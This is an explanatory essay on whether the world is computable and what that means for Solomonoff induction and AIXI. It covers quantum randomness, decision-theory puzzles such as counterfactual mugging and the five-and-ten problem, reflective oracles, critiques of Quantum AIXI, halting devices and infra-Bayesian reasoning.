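Suppose an agent can send its photon to the fair mirror or the 90/10 mirror. We draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and the photon goes through the fair mirror if u is below 0.5 and through the 90/10 mirror if u is below 0.9. If the agent picks the fair mirror and the photon bounces off, u must be at least 0.5. The photon would have gone through the 90/10 mirror if u is also below 0.9, which has a probability of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. This probability depends on how we model chance. If we draw a separate number for each mirror,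 it is 0.9. If we use one number but let the photon go through the fair mirror when u is at least 0.5, a bounce means that u is below 0.5, so the photon would certainly have gone through the 90/10 mirror.

All three constructions give the same probabilities for every possible experiment, because a photon can meet only one of the two mirrors first. They differ only in what would have happened if the photon had gone to the other mirror. This difference doesn't affect AIXI, whose formula uses only the probability of each percept under each action. A theory that depends on what would have happened needs more information than the Born rule provides.

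Because the construction works for any probabilities at all, its success is no evidence for determinism. It doesn't explain where the bits come from: they could stand for Bohm's starting positions, for the output of a short program, or for nothing that existed before the measurement. Nor does it determine whether the bits have a short description, which they would need before computable chances could become computable outcomes. (For pairs of distant particles, Bell's theorem also excludes bits that act only locally, provided that measurement independence holds.)

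### Agents as deterministic algorithms

Much recent decision theory removes chance from the agent as well. Its standard problems describe an agent as a program with known source code, inside a world that is also a program. One reason is that such an agent can have exact copies, and others can predict it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect. If the program is deterministic and both copies have the same inputs, they must make the same choice. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether each copy should then reason as if it were choosing for both.

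Determinism also lets theorists state precisely what is puzzling about choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

The agent would take the $5 if it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0". Taking the $5 would make the statement true, because in logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false. So a proof of the statement would guarantee its truth, and the agent's logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the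 $5.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that relaxing determinism by adding a little quantum noise to the agent's circuits often doesn't help. An agent that is 95% sure it is in the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. They also imagine an agent that always goes left because it expects to go right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case much else would go wrong too. The noise gives going right a positive probability, but for a reason unrelated to whether the right-hand path is any good.

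An agent does better if it sometimes picks an action at random, without being able to predict when, because it then learns what usually follows from each action. It can still learn the wrong lesson. In one example, a candidate for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read its source code. A rare random theft might do the candidate no harm, but a settled policy of stealing would lose it the job.

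If agents are not deterministic, their copies are not perfectly correlated. If each of two copies independently departs from the program's choice with probability 0.01, they still agree 98.02% of the time, so an argument that relies on their agreement is only slightly weaker. If each copy decides by flipping its own fair quantum coin, they agree only half the time, the same as two unrelated agents flipping coins. The copies still share the policy of flipping a coin, which a theory that evaluates policies can take into account.

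Chance limits prediction in the same way. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a second box containing a thousand dollars. If the outcome of a fair quantum coin is truly random, no predictor can be right more than half the time about a player who follows it. Robert Nozick's original 1969 version handles this with a rule that the predictor leaves the closed box empty for anyone it expects to randomise.

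### Matching pennies and reflective oracles

In some situations, agents need chance whether or not physics is deterministic. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If the second player is going to choose heads, the first will choose heads too, but then the second would have chosen tails. For any pair of fixed choices, one player would do better by switching, and if each program simulates the other, neither simulation ends.

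In classical game theory, each player should choose heads with probability one half. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) object that the classical theory gets this answer by treating players as special objects rather than as computations in the same world as everything else. They wanted agents that could reason about one another as ordinary parts of the environment.

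Their solution is an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. Each question gives a program and a number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and "no" if it outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. In the remaining cases, including when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, it may answer at random. This avoids the contradictions that would arise if its answers always had to be definite. A fixed-point theorem, of the kind Nash used for his equilibria, shows that such an oracle exists.

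Suppose two players in matching pennies each ask whether the other will choose heads with probability above one half. The first player chooses heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no, and the second does the opposite.

If the second player's probability of heads were above one half, the first player would get a "yes" and certainly choose heads. The second would then also get a "yes" and certainly choose tails, which is a contradiction. If the probability were below one half, the first player would certainly choose tails and the second would certainly choose heads, which is also a contradiction. The second player's probability of heads must therefore be exactly one half. The first player's must be one half too, since anything else would make the second player's choice certain. The oracle may randomise its answers to both questions in this case, and the only consistent solution is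 for it to answer "yes" half the time, which is the only source of the players' randomness.

Agents that must learn about their opponents face a further difficulty, the grain of truth problem. Each agent's prior must give positive probability to what the other actually does, even though the two are equally complicated. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to build such a prior. In matching pennies with known rules, Bayesian players who start from this prior converge to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If they care almost entirely about the current round, they end up choosing heads about half the time.

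The definition assumes the oracle's random answers without explaining their source. A quantum coin could supply them. A pseudo-random generator would suffice against an opponent with limited computing time, but not against an ideal predictor. If a 100-bit program produced all of one player's moves, an opponent who used the Solomonoff prior would guess wrongly at most 100 times, however long the game lasted, because each wrong guess adds at least one bit of log loss and the total loss cannot exceed 100 bits. Ideal agents who play each other forever therefore need bits that no program generates, so their world cannot have computable outcomes. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, as AIXI does.

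### A quantum coin and a digit of pi

Vladimir Nesov proposed the counterfactual mugging problem in 2009. A reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

Before the flip, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of zero. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses $100. Causal decision theory, which David Lewis among others defended, evaluates an action by what it causes, given what the agent now knows, so it recommends refusing. Evidential decision theory also recommends refusing, because it evaluates the action by what it is evidence for once the agent has taken the tails into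 account. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, also from 2009, recommends paying, because the agent's earlier self would have committed to it.

Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent card game that requires only a shrewd opponent. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. To keep that lower average, she has to hide low cards even when showing them would cost her nothing.

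If the coin is a photon at the fair mirror, the updateless advice is the same on every reading of quantum mechanics, because the earlier self always gives heads a probability of one half. But the reason for paying depends on the reading. On the branching reading, someone in another branch receives the $10,000, and the person who pays $100 can think of it as the price of a benefit to them. On the collapse reading, nobody receives anything, and the person pays only to keep to a plan that made sense earlier. Someone who rejects updateless reasoning but cares about people in other branches could consistently pay if she believes in branching and refuse if she believes in collapse.

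The same bet can use a distant digit of pi instead of a photon, with even as heads and odd as tails. Only the predictor has calculated the digit. It announces that the digit is odd and asks for $100. To someone who hadn't calculated the digit, the offer had the same expected value beforehand, $4,950. But the digit is odd in every branch and under every starting condition, so no one could ever have received the $10,000.

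In the digit case, the updateless advice depends on how much mathematics the earlier self knew. Standard Bayesian theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. An earlier self who fit that theory would already have known that the digit was odd, would have valued a commitment to pay at −$100, and would have refused. An earlier self who had not calculated the digit would have committed to paying. Dai's theory therefore recommends paying in the photon case, but it gives no single answer in the digit case until someone specifies what the earlier self knew. Defenders of causal and evidential decision theory disagree with updateless theorists about the photon, and updateless theorists still have to settle the digit case among themselves. That question is part of what Demski and Garrabrant call logical updatelessness, which they list as an open problem.

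The case for paying in both versions is that uncertainty has the same effect on a plan whatever its source. If the predictor repeats the offer with a thousand different uncalculated digits, about half will be even, and those who always pay will come out ahead by roughly $4.95 million. The case against is that, with a single digit, nothing fixes how ignorant the earlier self should be. The first decimal digit of pi is 1, which is odd, and hardly anyone would pay $100 because there was once a time when they didn't know that. For the photon there is a natural starting point, the state just before the measurement. (Methods such as logical induction assign probabilities to uncalculated digits, but those probabilities change with the time spent calculating.)

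If you can calculate the digit, you also have an option that you would not have with the photon. To predict what you would do if the digit were odd, the predictor may have to run a simulation in which it tells you that the digit is odd. If you calculate that the digit is even, you can infer that you are in the simulation and agree to pay at no cost. If the digit really is odd, you refuse. This policy is worth $5,000 beforehand, $50 more than always paying. The predictor can block it only by making sense of what you would do if a false mathematical statement were true. The agent in the five-and-ten problem faces the same kind of difficulty.

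The two cases differ in whether the earlier self could have deduced the result, not in whether physics is deterministic. In Bohm's theory, the photon's starting position determined its path, but the earlier self could not have deduced that position, so the updateless advice is still to pay. The advice is the same if quantum outcomes are pseudo-random, as long as nobody knows the program that generates them. If physicists found the program and its seed, the next photon's path could be computed in advance, like a digit of pi.

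### Quantum AIXI

AIXI treats quantum experiments as a source of classical data with certain probabilities. Perrier (2025), in *Quantum AIXI*, argues that a universal agent for a quantum world should be quantum throughout. In this model, the agent and the environment are both quantum systems and may be entangled, meaning that their joint state can't be split into a separate state for each. The environment is a quantum channel, a mathematical description of a physically possible change to a quantum state, including noise. The agent can either transform the state without measuring it, which preserves superpositions, or measure it. A measurement gives a classical result with the probability given by the Born rule and changes the state of the measured system.

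In place of the Solomonoff prior, Perrier uses a mixture of quantum states:

Ξ(a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K_Q(Q)) ρ_Q(a₁…aₘ), added up over the quantum environments Q.

Here ρ_Q is the state that Q prepares after the agent's actions, written as a density matrix, the quantum counterpart of a probability distribution. K_Q(Q) is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal quantum computer approximate Q to within a fixed error. Applying a measurement to the mixture Ξ gives ordinary probabilities for the measurement's results. If all the measurements are compatible, meaning that their order makes no difference, the mixture reduces to the classical prior and the agent to AIXI.

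The paper's main claim about foundations uses the Kochen–Specker theorem of 1967, which applies to quantum systems with three or more distinguishable states. The theorem tests the assumption that every possible result of every measurement is already marked "yes" or "no", with exactly one "yes" in each complete measurement. The same result can belong to several measurements, and for some finite sets of measurements, no assignment satisfies every constraint. A result therefore cannot in general be a pre-existing answer that is independent of what else the experimenter measures with it, which physicists call contextuality. Perrier concludes that a quantum agent cannot read its history as a list of properties that the environment had all along, and that its beliefs must track which measurements it made.

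That is correct about properties, but AIXI's history already includes the agent's actions, and choosing a measurement is an action. Hutter's definition doesn't require an environment to store a context-free answer for each result, meaning one that stays the same whatever else the agent measures with it. The environment only has to assign a probability to each percept, given the history and the latest action. The proof of the corollary also has a weak step, because it requires the agent to measure every result in a Kochen–Specker set in one final cycle. The set always contains incompatible measurements, which no single experiment can combine. The Kochen–Specker theorem itself holds and rules out environments with context-free answers, but classical AIXI was never limited to those.

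The convergence of the agent's beliefs to the true quantum state remains a conjecture. Perrier states as a theorem that the distance between them, measured by relative entropy, shrinks at least as fast as 1/t after t cycles. The theorem assumes that the environment doesn't change too erratically, the measurements are informative enough, the true environment has a finite description, and the total weight of its rivals is limited. But Perrier calls the proof an open question and offers a sketch. In it, Perrier argues that the distance at time t is no greater than it was at the start, and then divides the starting distance by t. This step does not follow, because a distance that never rises may stay constant. Solomonoff's classical argument avoids this problem by bounding the sum of the errors over all time, which forces the average error toward zero.

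A classical agent with computable Born probabilities can predict any measurement results that the model can. If a finite program describes a quantum environment with computable amplitudes, a classical computer can store the amplitudes as numbers, update them by multiplying matrices, and calculate the Born probabilities for every sequence of actions. This gives a computable stochastic environment, which AIXI's mixture already includes, so by dominance AIXI predicts almost as well as someone who knows the exact quantum description.

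Perrier claims that classical AIXI gives zero probability to the correlations between entangled particles that violate Bell's inequalities. This would be true if every classical environment consisted of separate parts that could not communicate. But in the paper's own example, the agent's action includes the settings of both detectors, so the environment program receives both settings and can return results with whatever correlation quantum mechanics predicts.

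The remaining advantage is speed. A general state of 50 qubits, the two-state units of a quantum computer, has 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵. Perrier considers environments that send photons through a network of mirrors and output where they emerge. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no classical agent with a reasonable time limit could accurately calculate the probabilities of these outputs, though classical methods may be good enough for environments with little entanglement. AIXI is an ideal agent with no time limit, so this advantage matters only for agents that someone might build.

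A quantum memory can also help an agent learn from fewer experiments, because the agent can store quantum states and measure several together. A classical agent could do the same if the memory were laboratory equipment that it operated through its actions. The memory would then be part of the environment, and AIXI's formula would apply unchanged.

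## Worlds that no program describes

Random sources are a mild case of uncomputability. No program prints an endless record from the fair mirror, but a one-line program gives the probability of every finite record. A world containing a device that solves the halting problem would be a worse case. We type in a program, and a lamp lights up if that program would eventually stop. The device involves no chance, so the correct answer always has probability 1. But no program can calculate the device's answers or their probabilities, because it would then solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can.

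### Random sources and halting devices

The forum post *An additional problem with Solomonoff induction* argues that the theory can't reliably tell these two cases apart. Its author finds true randomness plausible and halting devices almost unbelievable, although both are uncomputable. Commenters replied that the universal machine already reads random bits, so it can handle a stochastic world. Another commenter imagined a stone that flashes at random and, if broken in two, keeps flashing identically in both halves. The commenter worried that the predictor would have to store a new bit for every flash. A short program avoids this by reading each random bit once and copying it to both halves.

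The Solomonoff prior M does in fact separate coins from halting devices. Suppose the device tests the first n programs on a numbered list, and we write 1 for each program that halts and 0 for each that doesn't. This record has a very short description. If m of the n programs halt, a program that knows n and m can run all n side by side until m of them have stopped, and then it knows that the rest never will. For a million programs, m takes about 20 bits and n at most about 29. M's log loss on any string is at most K plus a constant, so M loses about 50 bits plus a constant on a million answers from the device. On a million coin flips, it loses about a million bits. (The short program may take longer to finish than any computable time limit allows. M's definition counts it anyway, but no real predictor could wait for it.)

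Random bits also don't help anyone compute anything new. Suppose a program that flips coins prints one particular infinite sequence with probability above one half. A deterministic program can find each digit of that sequence by simulating the possible coin flips until outcomes with a total probability above one half give the same digit. A halting device, by contrast, would answer a wide range of mathematical questions. To find out whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, we would write a program that searches for an exception and stops if it finds one, then use the device to check whether the program halts.

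### Why only the reasoning has to be computable

Nobody has found a device that solves the halting problem, but we can't prove that none exists. The usual defence of Solomonoff induction is that it needs only the claim of computable reasoning, which says that our own methods of prediction are programs, and so doesn't depend on such a proof.

Sterkenburg sets out the defence by treating each hypothesis as a forecaster. The mixture's prediction is a weighted average of all the forecasts. After each digit, the mixture multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the digit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two forecasters start with equal weights. One gives a probability of 0.9 that the next digit is a 1, and the other gives 0.5, so the mixture gives 0.7. If the digit is a 1, the weights become 0.64 and 0.36, and if both forecasters give the same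 probabilities again, the mixture gives 0.76. Over any sequence, the mixture's total log loss is at most one bit more than the better forecaster's.

This is the dominance bound applied to prediction methods instead of data sources. M's pool includes every computable predictor, so none of them can beat M by more than a fixed number of bits. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody could show that induction will succeed, but tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. M's guarantee is weaker because it limits total loss without ensuring convergence.

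Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, gives a further reason to base the theory on our methods and not on the world. He uses the equivalence between M and mixtures of theories to show that some theorists argued in a circle when they took Solomonoff's convergence theorem as proof that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. M is built on the assumption that a program can at least approach the source's probabilities from below, and the theorem shows that M succeeds when that assumption is true. Any Bayesian mixture over a countable list of theories succeeds in the same way if the truth is on its list.

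Levin considered this assumption the weakest of its kind, because M dominates every alternative on the list. But computability concerns what we can calculate, and Sterkenburg sees little ground for turning it into a constraint on nature. He finds it much more natural as a constraint on the methods that people can design.

### An object that emits Chaitin's constant

Suppose astronomers find an object that emits the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, Ω, one per second. Gregory Chaitin defined Ω as the probability that a universal computer halts when coin flips supply its program, where each program has to mark its own end. The digits of Ω are algorithmically random, so on their own they look like results from the fair mirror. M loses about one bit on each digit, and no computable predictor does noticeably better.

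Yet the first n digits of Ω are enough to solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. The method is to run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a program of ℓ bits halts, so that the total approaches Ω from below. Once the total reaches the number given by those n digits, no program of n bits or fewer that is still running can halt, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above Ω. The halting device spreads the same answers over a far longer record, which is why that record is compressible, unlike the digits of Ω.

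M can make use of the object. Suppose a lamp next to it shows, after the nth digit, whether a particular n-bit program halts. An astronomer who suspects that the object emits Ω gives each of its digits a probability of one half and uses the digits so far to work out what the lamp will show. Her method is a program, although it would run forever if the object's digits were too high. Levin's list still includes it, because the list allows programs that stop producing output. If the method takes 500 bits to write down, M's total loss never exceeds hers by more than 500 bits plus a constant.

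So M can exploit the object, even though it has no hypothesis that predicts the digits of Ω with certainty and so, in a sense, never represents the object as emitting Ω. The astronomer can't predict those digits either, and her belief that the object emits Ω helps her only through the method she bases on it. However, the bound covers the object and the lamp together, so in principle M could keep losing bits on the lamp while gaining them on the object. To rule this out, we can give the predictor the object's digits as an input, as AIXI receives its own actions, and count only its loss on the lamp. The same argument then limits that loss to 500 bits plus a constant. Such a predictor can give the lamp's correct answers a probability of only one half for a while, as if they were coincidences, but each such answer adds one bit toward that limit.

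### A standard that no program can meet

The defence is that M predicts about as well as any computable method. But M itself isn't computable, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method could do the same. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

Any program that gives probabilities for the next binary digit can be used to build a sequence that it predicts poorly. Each new digit is the one to which the program gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because the program is. The program loses at least one bit on every digit, while a predictor that follows the construction loses nothing. Laplace's rule, for example, starts with a tie, so the first digit is 0. The rule then gives another 0 a probability of two-thirds, so the second digit is 1, which restores the tie. The sequence alternates between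 0 and 1 forever, and Laplace's rule never predicts this simple pattern better than a coin flip would.

With Levin's semimeasures, a program can approach M(x) from below and M still dominates everything on the list, so they seem to avoid Putnam's argument. But a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimated ratio can go up or down as the estimates of both parts rise.

Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach M's predictions from below. If one could, we could extend a run of 1s until the program showed that M gave another 1 a probability above one half, then insert a 0 and start a new run. Each wait would end, because M eventually learns to predict any computable pattern. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would be wrong about it infinitely often, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem. A program can only produce guesses that eventually settle on M's prediction,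 without any sign of when they have settled. Halting devices wouldn't solve the problem, since Putnam's argument applies again to predictors that use them.

Anyone applying the theory therefore has to approximate it, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Different universal machines give different priors, but defenders of the theory reply that the differences disappear as data accumulate. They also reply that we can approximate M even though nobody can compute it. Sterkenburg reports Neth's 2023 argument that defenders can't give both replies, because two computable approximations may go on disagreeing however much data they share.

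Sterkenburg adds that for any computable method, we can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make the method count as an approximation to M. The advice to approximate M therefore rules out no computable method. The bound on M's loss still holds for M as an ideal predictor, including in uncomputable worlds. But it doesn't apply to any predictor that someone could run, so people who design predictors still have to choose and defend their assumptions about the data.

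The ideal predictor, M, also could not exist in a computable world. If a machine could display M's predictions to any number of digits, a program that simulated the machine's world could calculate M, which no program can do. The same holds if the program could calculate only the probabilities of events in that world, because the machine would display the correct digits with probability 1.

In such a world, people could even produce random data by following a fixed rule that involves no chance. Someone could generate an algorithmically random sequence, much like Hutter and Muchnik's α, by always writing down the digit to which M assigns the lower probability.

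### Hypotheses that no prior can express

Wei Dai argues in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* that a prior would still leave out some uncomputable worlds if it replaced programs with a richer language, such as a formal logic that can describe halting devices. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose an alien claims to have a box that correctly labels every sentence of the logic as true or false. A prior based on that logic cannot describe the box, so it gives the alien's claim a probability of zero. Dai thinks we would give the claim a small but positive probability.

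His other argument adapts Berry's paradox. For any prior P, let x be the smallest whole number to which P assigns a probability below some extremely small threshold. That definition is a short description of x, so a prior that favours short descriptions should assign x a probability above the threshold, but P by definition assigns it one below.

If P is computable, the argument shows only that P isn't universal. A short program can search for a number of this kind, so M gives the number a reasonable probability. If P is derived from M, no program can do this search, because no program can confirm that a probability is low while the estimate of it may still rise. A commenter argued along these lines that the description doesn't count, because nobody can use it to compute x. Dai answered that we can't be sure of this, because physics might be uncomputable in a way that lets someone build a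 device that finds x and shows it to us.

For prediction, the defence from computable reasoning deals with both cases. We couldn't list the alien box's correct answers either. We could only test the box against sentences we can prove or refute, and check that it never labels both a sentence and its negation true. Every such test is a computable method that M can match.

The defence is weaker for action than for prediction. If the alien charges for the box, the agent has to decide whether to buy it before getting any data from it, and a bound on log loss doesn't determine what the box is worth.

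### Is known physics computable?

*An additional problem with Solomonoff induction* claims, without proof, that all known laws of physics, including quantum physics, can be simulated to any precision. For theories of continuous fields, a proof would have to show that the results of a simulation on a grid converge at a computable rate as the grid gets finer.

For chances to be computable, a program only has to calculate each probability to whatever precision we ask for, as it can for a probability of 1/√2. It doesn't have to store exact real numbers. This answers some commenters' objection that a computer can't store such numbers, so no simulation could reproduce a law that stays exactly the same when we shift everything by an arbitrary distance.

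If a physical constant were uncomputable, the assumption that chances are computable could still be strictly false. But any finite experiment depends noticeably on only finitely many of the constant's digits, and a program can contain those digits.

The number of digits it needs depends on the law. In a chaotic classical system, small errors grow exponentially. A simple example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this shifts every digit one place to the left, so predicting each further step requires one more digit of the starting value.

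Quantum states are easier to calculate in this respect, because the deterministic law that governs them between measurements keeps the distance between any two states fixed, so errors add up instead of multiplying. If a program calculates each of a million steps to within 10⁻¹², the final state is off by at most 10⁻⁶. Quantum probabilities are therefore less sensitive to unknown digits than the paths of a chaotic classical system, even though the outcomes themselves may be unpredictable.

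Even a simple classical law can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable value. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved this in 1981 for the wave equation, which describes sound. It can happen when a spherical wave focuses at its centre. Let the wave start at rest, with a height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from the centre. If the wave travels at speed 1, its height at the centre after one unit of time is f(1) + f′(1), where f′(1) is the slope of the starting wave at distance 1.

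A program may be able to calculate a curve's height everywhere but not its slope at a particular point. Let sₙ be the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over those of the first n programs that halt within n steps, where k is a program's number on the list. Let the starting wave have slope sₙ at a distance of 2⁻ⁿ on either side of r = 1, and let the slope vary linearly between these points. At r = 1, the slope is the limit of the sₙ, and its kth binary digit is 1 exactly when program k eventually halts. No program can calculate this slope. A program can still calculate the height, because the slope always lies between 0 and 1, so ignoring it over a stretch of length 2⁻ⁿ changes the height by at most 2⁻ⁿ.

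This doesn't give us a halting device. The uncomputable value exists only at the exact centre at one exact instant. At any computable distance r from the centre, the height at that instant is

[(1 + r) f(1 + r) − (1 − r) f(1 − r)] / 2r,

which a program can calculate. A real microphone has a width, and real air consists of molecules. The theorem does show that a simple equation and a computable starting state don't guarantee computability, and that the answer can depend on which quantities we count as observable.

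In 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal and Lawrence Krauss, with co-authors, made a much broader claim, that undecidability rules out an algorithmic universe. They appeal to results such as Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that if a consistent theory includes enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, then some true statements can't be proved in the theory. They argue that if the fundamental theory of physics were like this, some physical truths would be beyond the reach of any algorithm, so no algorithm could generate the universe.

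The conclusion doesn't follow, because a computable world can have undecidable properties. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid changes step by step according to its present state and those of its eight neighbours. A few lines of code can calculate every step. Yet patterns on the grid can imitate any computer, so no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever die out. That question covers the pattern's endless future, whereas a program generating the world only has to calculate one step at a time. Faizal and Krauss could rule out an algorithmic universe only with a series of observations that no program could produce, and incompleteness theorems don't supply one.

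### Acting without a single set of probabilities

An uncomputable constant does little harm to prediction, but chances that change in an uncomputable pattern can do much more. Suppose a mirror's chance of letting a photon through switches between 0.9 and 0.1, following an algorithmically random sequence. Someone who knew the chance each time would lose about 469,000 bits on a million photons. The record almost certainly looks like fair coin flips to any computable predictor, which therefore loses about a million bits. M predicts nearly as well as the best computable predictor, but neither does as well as someone who knows the chances.

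There may be no correct probabilities for some kinds of uncertainty. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. In 2013 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that physics might contain a source of it, which he called freebits. These are quantum bits left over from the early universe whose states nobody could know, or even describe with well-founded probabilities. The Born rule gives the probabilities of measurement outcomes for a specified state, but it doesn't give a probability for the state itself. We also couldn't learn the state by measuring many copies of it, because quantum mechanics forbids exact copying of unknown states.

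Aaronson offered freebits as a speculation about free will. He doubted that the unpredictability of a radioactive atom had much to do with freedom, because the atom's statistics are perfectly regular. If freebits influenced people's brains, the people's behaviour might not even have reliable statistics.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, gives agents a way to act under such uncertainty. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. For each policy, the agent calculates the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then chooses the policy with the highest minimum.

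Suppose all we know about a mirror is that its chance of letting a photon through is between 0.2 and 0.6 and may change each time. A bet that pays $1 if the photon goes through is worth at least 20 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if it bounces off is worth at least 40 cents, so the agent prefers the second. But it can do better by flipping a fair coin to choose between them. If the photon's chance of going through is p, the expected reward is then ½p + ½(1 − p), which is 50 cents whatever p is. This works only if p doesn't depend on how the coin lands. As in matching pennies, the agent benefits from having its own source of randomness.

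Sets of distributions also let an agent learn part of a world without describing the rest. For example, an agent might hypothesize that every second digit is a 0 and the other digits could be anything. The set of distributions that fit this hypothesis has a short description, although most of the distributions in it are uncomputable. An agent that adopts the hypothesis can rely on the 0s without assigning probabilities to the other digits.

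If the agent updated each distribution separately on new evidence, it might abandon a plan it had earlier judged best. Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents this by keeping track of the reward the plan would have earned in histories that didn't happen.

The drawback of this approach is that it makes the agent cautious. If the set includes every possible environment, all policies may have the same worst case, and the theory then gives no basis for choosing between them. The agent still needs some reason to think that certain things won't happen, just as a Bayesian agent needs a reason for its prior.

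## A deterministic universe with many branches

Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a program could generate every possible record of the photons without random numbers, but no physicist could tell from its output which record is hers.

### A short program for every record

A program can keep a list of branches for the 90/10 mirror. It starts with one branch with amplitude 1 and an empty record. For each photon, the program splits every branch into two copies. In one copy, it adds a 1 to the record and multiplies the amplitude by √0.9. In the other, it adds a 0 and multiplies by √0.1. After two photons, the records 11, 10, 01 and 00 have amplitudes 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their squares, 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, are the Born probabilities.

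After 1,000 photons the list has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches, or about 10³⁰¹, but the program has grown only by the few bits needed to write the number 1,000. A realistic program would replace the splitting rule with the quantum laws for mirrors, detectors and people. Its length still wouldn't depend on the number of branches.

A whole is often simpler to describe than its parts. "Print every string of 1,000 bits" is a short instruction, but a typical string on the resulting list takes about 1,000 bits to describe, because the description has to specify which string it is, and the instruction for the full list doesn't.

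Suppose a physicist knows the program and has calculated every amplitude. A photon has just reached the detectors, but she hasn't looked yet. There are now two of her, one in each branch, with the same memories. Looking will tell her only which branch she is in, so her uncertainty is indexical, like that of someone who has a perfect map but doesn't know where she is on it. After 1,000 photons, the results in her notebook identify which branch she is in.

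Before the photon reaches the mirror, there is only one of her, and she already knows that she will have a successor for each result. This makes it harder to say what she is uncertain about. Defenders of branching disagree about whether she is really uncertain or should only make decisions as if she were.

### A program for the world and a program for the observer

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2010) argues that a theory of the whole universe is useless for prediction unless it includes the observer's location. His "complete" theory therefore has two programs. The world program, q, prints a string that encodes a universe's entire history. The observer program, s, reads that string and prints the data that one observer receives.

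A pair of programs qualifies only if it reproduces everything the observer has seen so far. Among the pairs that qualify, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total

Length(q) + Length(s),

and predicts the future by letting it run on. The old dispute about the solar system shows the trade-off. A Sun-centred model has simpler planetary motions than an Earth-centred one, but its observer program needs extra code to convert those motions into what astronomers see from Earth. If both models fit the data equally well, the Sun-centred model is better only if it saves more in q than it adds to s.

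Locating a person within our universe takes little information by this measure. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so an index number for the Sun takes about 75 bits. Choosing the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more bits, and choosing one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. For comparison, he guesses that a program for the known laws of particle physics and gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and perhaps a tenth of that in its shortest form. Besides locating the person, s also has to turn the physical state of the universe into the signals that reach this person's eyes.

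Hutter justifies minimising the total with a counting argument. Suppose every program of up to 1,000 bits is equally likely to have generated our data, and programs may have unused bits after their end. A 100-bit program then has about 2⁹⁰⁰ padded versions, while a 110-bit program has about 2⁸⁹⁰, so the shorter one is about a thousand times as likely. As the 1,000-bit limit is raised indefinitely, these probabilities approach the Solomonoff prior. The argument assumes that some program generates the world and that all programs start out equally likely, so it isn't evidence for either assumption.

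### A world that contains everything

Hutter tests his criterion on a universe that consists of an endless string of fair coin flips. Every finite pattern appears infinitely often in such a string. If we encoded the whole history of our universe as a finite string, it would appear there too, so in this sense the random string is a perfect theory of everything.

The string doesn't help us predict the next digit, because it contains every possible continuation of our past. Of the places where it matches our data so far, half continue with a 0 and half with a 1. Knowing our exact position would determine the next digit, but specifying that position takes about as many bits as writing down the data itself. A particular pattern of n digits typically first appears after about 2ⁿ digits, and writing down a number of that size takes about n bits.

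Hutter gives a version without chance for readers who doubt that true randomness exists. A very short world program prints the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), and the resulting string contains every finite pattern. To find our universe in the string, the observer program must contain the number whose binary digits encode our universe, and that number is itself the full description we hoped to avoid.

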